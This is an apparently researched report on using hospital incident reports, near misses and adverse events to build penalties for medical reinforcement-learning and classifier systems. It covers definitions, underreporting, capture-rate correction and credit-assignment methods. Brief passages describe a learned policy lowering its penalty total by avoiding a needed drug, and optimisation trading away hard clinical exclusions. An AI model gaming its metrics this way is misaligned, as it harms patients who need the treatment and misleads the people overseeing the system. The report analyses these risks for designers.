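# Turning Clinical Near Misses and Adverse Events into Penalties for Medical AI

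## Near misses, adverse events and penalties in learning systems

Some medical AI systems learn from records of past care to recommend which drug to give, at what dose, and when to stop. Designers can discourage an action by attaching a penalty to it, a number subtracted from the system's score whenever it chooses that action or comes close to choosing it. These penalties could be based on a hospital's records of adverse events, in which care injured patients, and near misses, in which it would have injured them had nobody noticed in time. Safety staff collect these records mainly so that people can read them and fix procedures. Using them to set penalties for a learning system is a newer idea and mostly untried in published work.

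### Harm, near-harm and error

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) funds PSNet, a patient-safety website whose definitions other safety bodies borrow. PSNet's primer *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) defines an adverse event as harm caused by medical care rather than by the patient's underlying disease. It defines a near miss as "an event or situation that did not produce patient injury ...", and includes cases where the patient avoided injury through early detection as well as luck.

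An adverse event need not involve a mistake. The primer describes a patient who had a stroke during angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The patient needed the test and the team performed it in the standard way, but the stroke was still an adverse event. An adverse event is preventable if it results from an error or from failure to use an accepted method of prevention. Clinicians use "complication" more loosely, for any unwanted medical problem that develops during an illness or its treatment, and only complications of treatment are adverse events. An archived AHRQ slide, *Questionnaire Content*, uses the word in its definition of an adverse event, with collapsed lungs and hospital-acquired infections among the examples.

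Whether the angiography stroke should count against a learning system depends on what the penalty is for. If the score credits the benefits of angiography, it should also include the small risk of stroke as a harm. If the penalty is meant to mark mistakes, counting the stroke would punish a correct decision. Separating the two cases requires judging whether the event was preventable, and that judgement is unreliable. According to AHRQ PSNet, even highly trained reviewers usually agree only moderately on whether an adverse event occurred at all, and they may also disagree about whether it was preventable. Standards for preventability can also change. Once a set of precautions had proved effective against bloodstream infections from central lines (catheters in large veins), reviewers might have begun to judge every such infection preventable.

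The same typing error can end as a near miss or a preventable adverse event. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe a methotrexate prescription to take 20 mg by mouth once weekly that someone types into the pharmacy's computer as once daily. The patient would then take seven times the intended dose. If the pharmacist checking the entry notices the discrepancy and sends it back, the event is a near miss. If the pharmacist overlooks it and the patient follows the label, the resulting preventable adverse event can be pancytopenia, a collapse in every type of blood cell, and even death.

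Safety bodies disagree on how to classify an error that reaches the patient but does no harm. Suppose the patient receives the wrongly labelled bottle, remembers the word "weekly" and telephones the pharmacy. Under AHRQ's definition this is a near miss; the primer's own example is a patient who notices that the nurse has handed him somebody else's pills. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reserves "near miss" for events that never reached a patient, and calls almost the same pill story an "incident". Health.mil's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023), the US military's definition, puts errors that reached the patient without injury in a separate category, the no-harm event. At the other extreme, the glossary of the National Patient Safety Foundation, NPSF (2010), counts it as a close call when a patient with a penicillin allergy receives penicillin and happens not to react.

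AHRQ's broader definition of a near miss suits penalties better, because an unsafe action is equally unsafe whether or not it reaches the patient. But a designer who pools reports from hospitals that define near misses differently will count different kinds of events as near misses.

### Classifiers, policies and their scores

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, a classifier could compare the prescriber's direction with the technician's typed version and output a probability *p* that the two conflict. The standard way to build a classifier is supervised learning, in which the program trains on examples that come with the right answer. A loss measures how wrong each output is. A common choice is −ln *p* when the two directions conflict and −ln(1 − *p*) when they agree. If they conflict, a classifier that outputs 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, while one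 that outputs 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until the average loss stops falling.

This plain loss gives the same penalty to a missed overdose and an equally confident false alarm. Cost-sensitive learning penalizes some errors more than others, for instance by multiplying the loss on missed overdoses by ten.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, such as medical treatment, where today's dose affects the patient's condition tomorrow. A classifier, by contrast, handles one case at a time. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic parts of reinforcement learning. The state is a description of the patient at one moment, the action is the treatment, and the reward is a number that follows each action.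 A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* describes a policy that selects one of 36 combinations of target body temperature and blood pressure every two hours. The policy receives 50 points if the patient is alive at 28 days and −50 if the patient has died. Before then, each change in a standard organ-failure score (higher is worse) is multiplied by −0.3 and added to the total, so a two-point deterioration subtracts 0.6. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a death three days (36 steps) ahead counts as about −35 at the time of the decision.

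The designer of such a system can include harm in the reward by subtracting λ × harm at each step, where λ sets how much benefit offsets one unit of harm. Alternatively, the designer can track harm separately and require its expected total to stay below a limit, which is a safety constraint. With the first method, a large enough expected benefit can outweigh the penalty. On the brain-injury scale, survival and death lie 100 points apart, so, ignoring the discount, a penalty of 20 for a forbidden dose is outweighed as soon as the system estimates that the dose raises the chance of survival by more than 20 percentage points. That estimate may only reflect sparse data. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns against expressing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can trade them away.

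### Learning without experiments on patients

Programs that play chess or Go improve by trial and error, and the games they lose harm no one. A medical system that learned this way would be experimenting on patients. To discover that daily methotrexate is dangerous, it would have to recommend it and wait for patients' blood counts to fall. Rare harms are even harder to learn about this way, because a complication that affects one patient in a thousand can be detected reliably only after many thousands of treatments.

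A good simulator would avoid the problem, but *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, a study of treatment for sepsis (organ failure caused by infection), reports that none exists for exploring safe limits in that condition. Experiments are feasible in low-risk care. Zhao points to mobile-health programmes that randomise the messages they send to patients' phones, where a poor choice may only annoy the patient.

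For treatment itself, researchers rely on offline reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from stored records of what clinicians did and how patients fared, without trying anything new. Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare* gives the same reason for this choice and notes its drawback, a very limited opportunity to explore alternatives. If no doctor ever gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, the records cannot show what would have happened. Zhao observes that millions of records can hold almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state.

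Sparse data affects penalties more than most parts of the method, because competent clinicians seldom give obviously dangerous treatments and the records therefore contain few examples of the actions a designer wants to discourage. When a colleague intercepts a dosing error, the list of drugs the patient received shows only the correct dose. Many offline algorithms handle sparse data by staying close to what clinicians usually did, which Zhao accepts as evidence of statistical caution but not as proof of clinical safety.

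### From an event to a penalty

Before the mistyped methotrexate order can change what a system recommends, the pharmacist must record it in enough detail for somebody to reconstruct what happened. Somebody must then work out which action was responsible. The doctor's choice of weekly methotrexate may have been excellent; the fault lay in the typing, or in software that made "daily" too easy to select. A system that checks typed directions can learn from this event, but a policy that chooses drugs and doses probably should not, and penalizing it for prescribing methotrexate would be a mistake.

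The designer must then set the size of the penalty. Because nobody was hurt, the size has to be based on an estimate of how likely the error was to reach the patient and how much harm it would have done. The designer must also choose a learning rule: a heavier weight in a classifier's loss, a subtraction from a policy's reward, a safety constraint, or an outright block on the action. Finally, the designer must test whether fewer patients come to harm. A falling penalty total is weak evidence of this, because a policy can lower it by avoiding methotrexate altogether, even for patients who need it.

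### What researchers have built

Searches of PubMed, preprint servers and the open web in 2026 found no published system that feeds hospital near-miss reports directly into the reward of a treatment policy. Such a system may still exist, because a hospital or vendor may have built one without publishing it, or authors may have described one in terms the searches missed.

The closest published system comes from residential care. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Responses in Care Processes*, Verhoef and Lu (2023) used 21,384 staff reports from a Dutch organisation about aggressive incidents involving 1,115 clients with intellectual impairments. They treated the type of aggression as the state and the staff's response as the action, and grouped incidents no more than nine days apart into one episode. They took the penalties from published work on severity: −4 if the next incident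 was an assault on a person, −3 for self-injury, −1 for damage to objects, and a further −2 if staff had used force or seclusion. A response earned +1 if no further incident followed in the episode. For example, holding a client by force scored −6 if an assault followed.

The learned policies barely differed from ordinary practice. In a simulation built from the same reports, always taking the staff's most frequent response averaged −1.105 per episode, and the two learning algorithms did slightly worse, at −1.127 and −1.168. When Verhoef and Lu kept only episodes of three or more incidents, usual practice did slightly worse, at −7.342 against −7.266 and −7.275. These differences were statistically significant, but almost any gap would be with a million simulated episodes. The study shows that staff-written reports can supply states, actions and penalties, but not whether clients would be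 any safer. It also concerns aggression, which is different from harm caused by treatment.

Pais and colleagues used near misses to evaluate their system, MEDIC, but not as penalties in training. MEDIC drafts medication directions for Amazon Pharmacy and flags conflicts between the prescriber's text and the technician's. It was trained on 1,000 expert-annotated directions and synthetic variants. When tested on records of past near misses, it flagged 95.1% of the errors. In live use, the outcome measure was the near-miss rate, which fell by 33%. This second figure comes from a before-and-after comparison, a design whose limits Pais and colleagues acknowledge.

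Most computational work on incident reports is meant to help human readers. Chen, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation*, rank reports so that investigators see the serious ones first. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* tests language models on analyzing the causes of radiotherapy incidents. Lack of data cannot fully explain why so little of this work uses reports to train learning systems, since *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture* lists open collections that include a national Japanese database of near misses and adverse events. A more likely obstacle is that training a policy requires data on the patient's condition before and after each decision, which a short narrative about a single event rarely includes.

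Designers of treatment policies have therefore usually based their penalties on recorded deaths instead. *Smart Imitator* describes mortality as the primary reward in earlier work, but a delayed and infrequent one. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026), one policy minimised only pain, while a second minimised both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge, with death weighted ten times as heavily as pain. Death is a crude stand-in for an adverse event, because many intensive-care patients die of their disease even with good treatment.

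Penalties based on physiological thresholds can apply before a patient is harmed. *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning* concerns givinostat, a drug for a disorder in which the body makes too many blood cells. The reward drops to zero, its lowest value, if platelets fall below 75 × 10⁹ per litre or white cells below 3 × 10⁹ per litre, however good the other results are. A patient with a platelet count that low may not bleed, so this penalty is closer to a near-miss signal than most are.

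Other designers ask experts to name the hazards in advance. Clinicians did this when a team retrained the AI Clinician, a policy for sepsis, and University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) reports fewer unsafe recommendations afterwards. Some systems that recommend drug combinations subtract points for pairs that adverse-event databases link to harm. A few designs use recorded complications. For example, *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning* adds reward for declining a donor organ that later failed in another patient, assuming that such organs were of lower quality on average. *medR* (2026) includes a penalty that grows with the dose, whether or not an adverse event occurs.

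Terms in this literature can be misleading. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025) gives negative rewards for "adverse events", but uses the term for unplanned emergency visits and hospital admissions from any cause. This definition includes an emergency visit for an asthma flare-up but excludes a drug injury that doesn't send the patient to hospital.

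The intercepted methotrexate order would trigger almost none of these signals, because the patient took the right dose, had stable blood counts and survived. Unless a designer had listed that particular overdose as a hazard, the only record of the error would be whatever the pharmacist wrote down.

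## What incident reports record and which events they miss

The pharmacist who catches the mistyped methotrexate order would normally describe it on an electronic form. Such forms usually have fields for when and where the event happened, the roles of the people involved, the patient's age and sex, the type of event, its severity, and a free-text description (Boxley, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2023, *A text mining approach to categorize patient safety event reports*). The types are broad, such as "fall", "medication" or "lab", and vary between hospitals. Almost anyone who works at the hospital can file a report. Fong, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *Does one size fit all?*, mention porters, cleaners and administrators as well as nurses and doctors, and say the reports mix clinical and everyday language.

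### What a learning system needs from a report

A form that lists the type as "medication" and the severity as "near miss" does not identify the action that a penalty should discourage, and the narrative may not either. Working with 3,861 medication reports, Boxley and colleagues cut a standard list of 14 kinds of error to eight because some narratives were too vague to separate similar kinds, such as wrong strength and wrong concentration. A policy that selects doses would need the drug, the number of milligrams, the route and the frequency, both as the doctor intended them and as they actually were.

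Designing a penalty would also require knowing the patient's state when the decision was made. For methotrexate, that includes kidney function and blood counts, which are in the health record but not the incident report, so the designer has to match the report to the record. Tabaie, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Applying machine learning and natural language processing to patient safety event reports*, began with 12,466 reports about diagnosis and imaging from one US hospital group. They discarded 22% because the description was missing or lacked enough detail to use, and then could not match 23% of the rest to a health record. That left 7,467 reports, 60% of the original number. Even a matched record helps only if the report gives the time of the decision, because otherwise the designer cannot tell which blood test the doctor had seen.

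Incident reports omit the times when staff took the same action and nothing went wrong, and this is the hardest information to recover. *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (Krifors, Beskow and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Västmanland, a Swedish region where staff administer about 2.7 million doses and file about 13,000 incident reports a year. Of these reports, 5–6% concern medication errors, which is roughly one medication report for every 3,500 to 4,200 doses. This ratio is almost useless for judging any particular drug. To estimate one drug's risk, a designer would have to divide the number of reports about it by the number of doses given to similar patients. The dose counts would have to come from medication records, because the incident system does not hold them.

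### Turning narratives into labels

The free text often contains details missing from the other fields, and programs can convert some of it into labels for a learning system. In *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports* (2017), Wang, Coiera and colleagues trained classifiers to sort Australian reports into ten incident types and four severity levels. The narratives were short, averaging 79 words in the state-wide system that supplied the training data and 63 in a second system at a teaching hospital.

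Wang and colleagues turned each report into a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every vocabulary word it contained. For each pair of categories, they then trained a support vector machine, a program that finds the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. The ten incident types, plus a category for all other incidents, make 55 pairs. To classify a new report, they applied these programs one at a time, each eliminating one category, until only one was left. The training set contained equal numbers of reports from every category, although real reports are very unevenly spread across them.

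The F-score combines two measures into one number: recall, the share of true cases that a classifier finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. For incident type, the average F-score was 78.3% on a test set with equal numbers in each category, 73.9% on reports in realistic proportions, and 68.5% on reports from the teaching hospital.

Severity was much harder to classify. Among some 4,800 reports in realistic proportions, only 25 described events of extreme risk. The classifier found 21 of them, a recall of 84%, but it also wrongly flagged about 167 other reports, so its precision was 11.2%. On the teaching hospital's reports, precision was 6.8%. The same classifier had reached a precision of 92.3% when a quarter of the test reports were extreme, so precision fell mostly because such events are rare.

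The false alarms are a particular problem for anyone setting penalties. Wang and colleagues found that 70% of them in the state-wide data, and 85% in the hospital's, were near misses or events with minor consequences in which the reporter had described what could have happened. A penalty for actual harm could therefore count a death that someone had only feared. Human labels aren't fully reliable either. The same error analysis found 18 reports involving patient deaths that people had failed to label as extreme. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 446 staff from seven hospitals could not agree on whether five of 14 video scenes showed a fall.

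Tabaie and colleagues tried a narrower task, finding reports of missed or delayed diagnoses of heart and blood-vessel disease. A research associate read all 7,467 reports, with clinicians helping on unclear ones, and found that 1,249 qualified. The best classifier, which combined many small decision trees, found 64.2% of the qualifying reports in the test set, and 86.6% of the reports it flagged qualified. Tabaie and colleagues think it could help human reviewers but may miss too many cases, about a third, to work alone.

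The labels may not be fully reliable either. A second reader checked 75 reports, confirmed the ten errors the first reader had marked, and found two more. One published example of a cardiovascular diagnostic error is a handover at which nobody mentioned a patient's low blood sugar, which hardly seems to fit that label. Tabaie, Boxley and Fong all work at MedStar Health, so much of this evidence comes from a single organisation's reports.

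Tabaie's team and Boxley's team both deleted all numbers from the report text before training. That is reasonable for sorting reports by theme, but it would make the text unusable for a dosing penalty because it removes the dose.

Language models can keep the numbers and take account of word order. Krifors and colleagues used o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, to identify which Swedish reports described medication errors. When they gave it examples of earlier classifications, its answers matched the manual labels only about half the time, because the more than 500 people who assigned those labels had done so inconsistently. Written rules raised agreement to about 75%. The final version added experienced pharmacists' unwritten rules of thumb and a second prompt that criticised each answer. It repeated this cycle several times for each report, producing six answers, and Krifors and colleagues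 suggest sending a report to a human when no more than four of the six agree.

The model agreed with two pharmacists on a yes-or-no question in 192 of 200 new reports (96%). Krifors and colleagues describe the 200 as medication error reports, and the question was easier the more of them actually involved an error. Agreement fell to 76.5% on the harder task of identifying which stage of the process had failed, such as prescribing, dispensing or administration. A penalty depends on identifying the right stage, because a program that filed the methotrexate typing error under prescribing would penalize the wrong decision.

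Language models can also fill in specific fields. Rango, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Based Approach for Coding Information from Free-Text*, used them to extract the location of a fall and any injury from Italian reports. In principle the same method could extract a drug and a dose, but only if the person who filed the report wrote them down.

### How many events reach the record

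Better text analysis cannot recover events that nobody reported. To measure how many go unreported, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General (OIG) reviewed the medical records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and identified 299 harm events (*Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, 2025). It then asked the hospitals whether each event had entered an incident reporting system or any other surveillance system, and received answers about 266.

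The main report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, found that hospitals had captured 94 of the harm events in its sample, or 35%, and missed 49%. OIG could not tell whether hospitals had captured the remaining 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The true capture rate in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 35% to 51%.

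OIG defined harm broadly to cover undesirable outcomes of care "regardless of preventability, severity or cause", including failure to provide needed care (quoted in BenefitsPRO, 2025). Many hospitals use narrower definitions, which explains much of the gap. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* adds that they saw these events as part of normal care, such as known complications and side effects. For another 20%, staff could not separate the event from the patient's underlying disease. Recording the event was not standard practice in 16% of cases (Fierce Healthcare gives 18%), 8% should have been captured, and 4% came to light only after discharge.

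These reasons matter more for penalties than the overall share of events missed. If hospitals missed events at random, every treatment's count would shrink by about the same proportion, and the ranking of treatments would stay the same. But staff leave out known complications and side effects, which are the harms that a treatment policy has to weigh against benefits. A drug with a familiar side effect may generate fewer reports than a drug with a rare and surprising one, even if the first drug injures more people.

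In OIG's sample, hospitals were no more likely to capture events that caused severe harm than those that caused temporary harm. They missed events connected with surgery and procedures more often than others. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%), followed by monitoring patients in real time (40%). Most of the captured events did not come from staff-written reports, so a designer who used incident reports alone would probably have fewer than the 94 events.

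In 2012, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated a lower capture rate of 14%. Hospital administrators said that staff had not perceived 61% of all harm events as reportable, and that another 25% were of a kind staff usually reported but had not in these cases. OIG interprets the increase since then as a sign of improvement. It probably is, but some of the apparent gain could come from counting more systems, because the 2012 figure covers only incident reporting systems while the 2025 figure also includes other kinds of surveillance.

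Databases outside the hospital capture an even smaller share of events. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, but hospitals reported five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. The unreported events included two that had contributed to patients' deaths. These totals exclude anything hospitals sent to patient safety organizations, which collect reports under legal protection. The US Food and Drug Administration's adverse-event database also depends on somebody choosing to report, as does TWOSIDES, a collection of drug-pair side effects derived from that database.

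Near misses are probably even scarcer, because they leave no injury in the medical record for a reviewer to find. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) cites estimates that voluntary systems capture as few as 5–10% of safety incidents, with near misses especially underrepresented. Krifors and colleagues cite a figure of around 1% for medication errors.

### More danger or more reporting

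Low capture rates are harder to handle when they change over time. Suppose a pharmacy dispenses 100,000 doses in each of two quarters, and its near-miss reports rise from 10 to 20. As'ad recommends expressing pharmacy near misses per 10,000 doses, so the rate rises from 1 to 2. The same increase could have different causes. If staff reported 5% of near misses in both quarters, the actual number rose from 200 to 400 and the pharmacy became more dangerous. If a campaign persuaded staff to report 10% instead of 5%, the actual number stayed at 200.

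As'ad tries to separate these explanations by comparing near misses with other evidence, including recorded harm, total reports, the number of doses or patient-days, and staff surveys about safety culture. A rise in near misses with flat or falling harm suggests that staff are intercepting more errors and reporting more openly. If total reports rise as well, the culture may be improving while the hospital is also under strain. A fall in both near misses and harm could mean that staff have stopped reporting, so As'ad treats it as a reason to check morale and whether the harm data are complete. The framework is a proposal for managers, which As'ad illustrates with invented numbers and has not tested in a hospital. It also relies partly on harm counts, which are underreported too.

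A manager can investigate a rise in reports before acting on it. If a reporting campaign doubled the number of reports, a learning system that based its penalties on the latest quarter's count would double the penalties for the pharmacy's ordinary choices. If staff on a ward stopped filing reports, the penalties for that ward would disappear.

### Correcting for selective reporting

The same distortion arises between treatments. Suppose treatments A and B each cause 20 adverse events in 1,000 uses, and staff report half of the events for A but only a tenth for B. The hospital then has ten reports for A and two for B. A penalty proportional to the count is five times as large for A, although the two are equally dangerous. If the treatments were otherwise equal, a policy choosing between them would favour B until B caused 100 events in 1,000 uses, five times as many as A.

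Dividing by the number of uses does not help, because both treatments have 1,000. The designer also needs the capture rate, the share of events that staff report:

estimated risk = reports ÷ (capture rate × uses)

The estimated event rate is 10 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000) for A and 2 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000) for B. Both equal 2%, the true rate. But this correction requires a separate capture rate for each treatment. Staff reported 12 of the 40 events across both treatments, or 30%. Applying that average to each gives estimates of 3.3% and 0.7%, which still differ by a factor of five. A national figure such as OIG's therefore cannot correct the comparison, even if it is accurate.

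To estimate the capture rate for a specific treatment, reviewers have to look for events independently of the reports, usually by reading medical records as OIG's reviewers did. To find about 50 events caused by B, they would have to read the records of 2,500 uses. If staff had reported five of those 50, the estimated capture rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 21%. The two reports about B would then be compatible with anything from about 9 to 46 events in 1,000 uses, and the range would be wider still if it allowed for chance variation in the number of reports. The reviewers would also already have a direct estimate of B's risk, 50 events in 2,500 uses, which is better than any estimate based on the reports. The correction is worthwhile mainly when a hospital can measure the capture rate once and apply it to later reports, or to reports from similar hospitals,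 which works only if reporting habits stay the same.

A cheaper method compares two incomplete sources. Suppose staff reports contain 10 of treatment A's events, automated monitoring detects 12, and 6 appear in both. Monitoring found 6 of the 10 reported events, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all events, so the total would be 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. The calculation assumes that events the monitor detects are no more or less likely to be reported than other events. This is doubtful in hospitals, where a dramatic bleed is likely to appear in both sources and a slow decline in neither, which makes the estimate too low.

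Dividing the number of reports by the capture rate cannot correct for underreporting when a treatment has no reports, because the result is still zero. This may be the usual situation for known complications that staff never think of reporting. A designer would have to estimate the risk from clinical trials or medical records instead, and use incident reports to find kinds of error that nobody had listed, for which they are better suited.

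The capture rate may also vary between patients who receive the same treatment. Staff who have trouble telling an injury from the underlying disease will have the most trouble with the sickest patients. The treatments these patients receive already look worse because doctors choose them for people at higher risk. The capture rate could also vary with race and language. If staff reported fewer of the harms suffered by patients who speak little English, penalties would underestimate the risks of the treatments those patients receive.

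Evidence on this last point is suggestive at best. In Tabaie and colleagues' data, Black patients made up 49.6% of the patients with a reported cardiovascular diagnostic error and 44.7% of the patients with other reports. Spanish speakers made up 0.9% of the first group and 1.5% of the second, but the first group included only ten Spanish speakers, and the overall difference by language could easily be due to chance. Tabaie and colleagues did not adjust for other differences between the patients, and they warn that reporting habits could explain the pattern. Everyone in the comparison already had a report, so it cannot be used to determine whose injuries went unreported. As'ad cites a 2024 review of disparities in voluntary reporting. The most direct test would be to find harms in medical records and compare the share that staff had reported for each group of patients.

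### Confidentiality

US law restricts access to some of these reports. HHS OIG notes that the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects information that hospitals send to patient safety organizations, which Boxley and colleagues describe as legally secure environments for analysing safety data. It is unclear whether the Act permits anyone to train a treatment policy on that information, and searches in 2026 found no ruling or official guidance. Boxley's and Tabaie's teams both trained classifiers on their own organisation's reports with approval from its research ethics board, so in-house safety research is evidently possible. A company that wanted to pool reports from many hospitals and sell the resulting system could not assume it had the same permission.

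## Tracing harm back to earlier treatment decisions

Even when a hospital can match an incident report to the patient's health record, the time on the report is often when somebody noticed the harm. The decision that led to it may have come hours earlier. Suppose a patient is on a morphine drip after surgery. At 2 p.m. a doctor doubles the dose, and at 4 p.m. a colleague adds a sedative. At 6 p.m. a nurse finds the patient barely breathing, gives naloxone to reverse the morphine, and files a report. A program that attached the penalty to the treatment recorded at 6 p.m. would penalize the naloxone.

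Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions contributed to a later outcome. Here the morphine, the sedative or the combination could be responsible. The cause could also lie outside the treatment choices, where a policy that only chooses doses cannot fix it. If the ward was short of nurses that afternoon, or the oxygen monitor's alarm had failed, the same doses might have been safe on another day.

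Ordinary reinforcement learning passes penalties backwards by estimating the total future reward for each state and action, then updating the estimate for one step using the estimate for the next. A bad outcome at 6 p.m. lowers the estimate for adding the sedative at 4 p.m., which in turn lowers the estimate for doubling the morphine at 2 p.m. This works well with plenty of examples, but deaths in intensive care are a noisy signal of how good the treatment was. *medR* warns that learning from deaths alone can therefore become "superstitious". In its experiments, a policy trained only on mortality scored worse than the alternatives on agreement among patients who survived.

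*medR* shortens the gap between action and signal by rewarding immediate improvements in the patient's physiology. This makes credit assignment easier, but a quick signal may leave out the most important harm. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, the policy that minimised only pain chose actions associated with higher mortality up to 30 days after discharge.

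### Spreading one signal over several steps

A designer can also keep the late signal and divide it among the steps that led up to it. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) start from recorded episodes in which a person or an automatic monitor called a stop at the first unsafe step, if there was one. They discard everything after the stop. Stopped episodes are labelled 1 and all others 0.

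They then train a sequence model, a neural network that reads the states and actions in order, to predict the label. After each step *t* the model has a prediction Ĉₜ based on everything so far. The cost of the step is the rise in that prediction:

cₜ = Ĉₜ − Ĉₜ₋₁ + δₜ

The prediction before the first step counts as zero. The correction δₜ is zero until the last step, where it equals the true label minus the final prediction.

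Suppose the model's predictions for the morphine patient are 0.05 at noon, 0.10 after the doctor doubles the dose, 0.60 after the sedative, and 0.90 at 6 p.m. The penalties for the first three steps are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.50. The penalty for the last step is 0.40, which is the 0.30 rise in the prediction plus a correction of 0.10. The four penalties add up to 1, the original label.

Half the penalty now falls on the sedative, which seems reasonable. But the doubled morphine dose receives a penalty of only 0.05, even though the sedative might have been harmless without it. If the doctors had made the two changes in the opposite order, the morphine would probably have received the larger share. The step when the nurse gave naloxone still receives 0.40. Since the method discards whatever happened after the stop, the training data would not show that the naloxone worked.

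The same arithmetic can penalize the dangerous step in a near miss even if nobody reports it, provided that the model has learned from other patients that the step is dangerous. If the nurse notices the patient becoming drowsy and stops the drip in time, and nobody labels the episode unsafe, the predictions might be 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20. The sedative still receives a penalty of 0.50, but the last step receives −0.60, a credit for the rescue, and the total is zero. If the designer labels near misses as unsafe, the total becomes 1, and some of the penalty can fall on the nurse's intervention. To avoid this, the designer would have to end the episode at the dangerous step instead of at the moment somebody caught it.

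Gelo and colleagues prove that dividing the cost among steps does not change which policies satisfy a safety constraint, or which of those policies is best. The proof requires the step costs to add up to the original label in every episode, and the correction at the last step ensures that they do, however bad the model's predictions are. The theorem would hold even for a model that predicted 0.9 from the first step of every episode, which would put almost all the cost of a stopped episode on that first step. The proof therefore does not show that the method finds the right step. Gelo and colleagues also claim that dividing the cost makes learning easier in practice, because the program has a cost to learn from at every step instead of a single 1 at the end.

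The proof also requires undiscounted costs, a condition Gelo and colleagues do not state. Their definition of total cost discounts later costs, but their proof adds them up without discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the original label of 1 at the fourth step counts as 0.9³, or 0.729. The divided costs add up to 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.81 × 0.50 + 0.729 × 0.40, or about 0.792. A policy whose episodes all looked like this one would satisfy a limit of 0.75 under the original label but exceed it after the division.

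The gap widens the further back a penalty is moved. At γ = 0.99, a penalty moved 36 steps earlier counts about 1.4 times as much. A designer can restore the equality by not discounting penalties, or by training the model to predict the discounted total and dividing each step's share by the discount that will apply to it.

### Tests on driving and a robot arm

Gelo and colleagues tested the method on simulated highway driving and on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target near a forbidden region. For each task they generated 5,000 episodes, using policies trained to do the task well without regard for safety. In the driving task, an episode became unsafe when the car came within 0.2 distance units of another vehicle. This report counts that as a near miss because the cars need not touch.

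The researchers compared the method with three alternatives: one that ignored safety, one that used the single cost at the stop, and one that used a classifier to estimate how dangerous each state and action was. For each method, they tried five limits on expected cost, trained three policies at each limit, and ran the policy with the fewest violations through 1,000 simulated episodes. A hospital, by contrast, would have to choose among its policies without trial runs on patients.

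The divided costs produced fewer violations than the alternatives on both tasks. Gelo and colleagues report a roughly fivefold reduction but do not say which alternative they are comparing against. On the driving task, they found no statistically significant loss of performance compared with the policy that ignored safety (p = 0.35). That comparison appears to rest on only five training runs per method, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss. Violations fell whether the driving data came from skilled policies, random actions, or an equal mixture of the two.

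Two further driving tests used faulty labels. One moved the stop by up to 15 steps in either direction, and the other swapped the "safe" and "unsafe" labels on a random 20% of episodes. Violations rose less with the divided costs than with the single cost or the classifier.

Tolerance of badly timed labels would be useful in hospitals, where reports are often vague about timing. But these tests reversed labels at random, so they do not measure tolerance of the systematic errors in hospital reports. Staff usually notice harm late, which pushes labels later, and they tend to leave out known complications and side effects. An unreported event would enter the training data as a safe episode and teach the model that the steps before it were safe.

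The method has not been tested in medicine, although Gelo and colleagues mention clinical decision support as a possible use. It also finds only statistical links. Gelo and colleagues concede in their conclusion that it identifies risky situations rather than actions that cause harm, although elsewhere they describe the divided costs as recovering "meaningful temporal causality". The distinction matters in medicine because doctors start powerful drugs when a patient is deteriorating, so the predicted risk may jump at the step when the drug appears. The method would then attribute to the drug a decline that had already begun, a case of confounding by indication.

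### Finding dead-ends

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, looked for treatments to avoid. They argue that stored records contain too few alternatives to identify the best treatment, but may contain enough bad outcomes to identify some dangerous treatments. Their central idea is the dead-end, a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment is given, though possibly not for some time.

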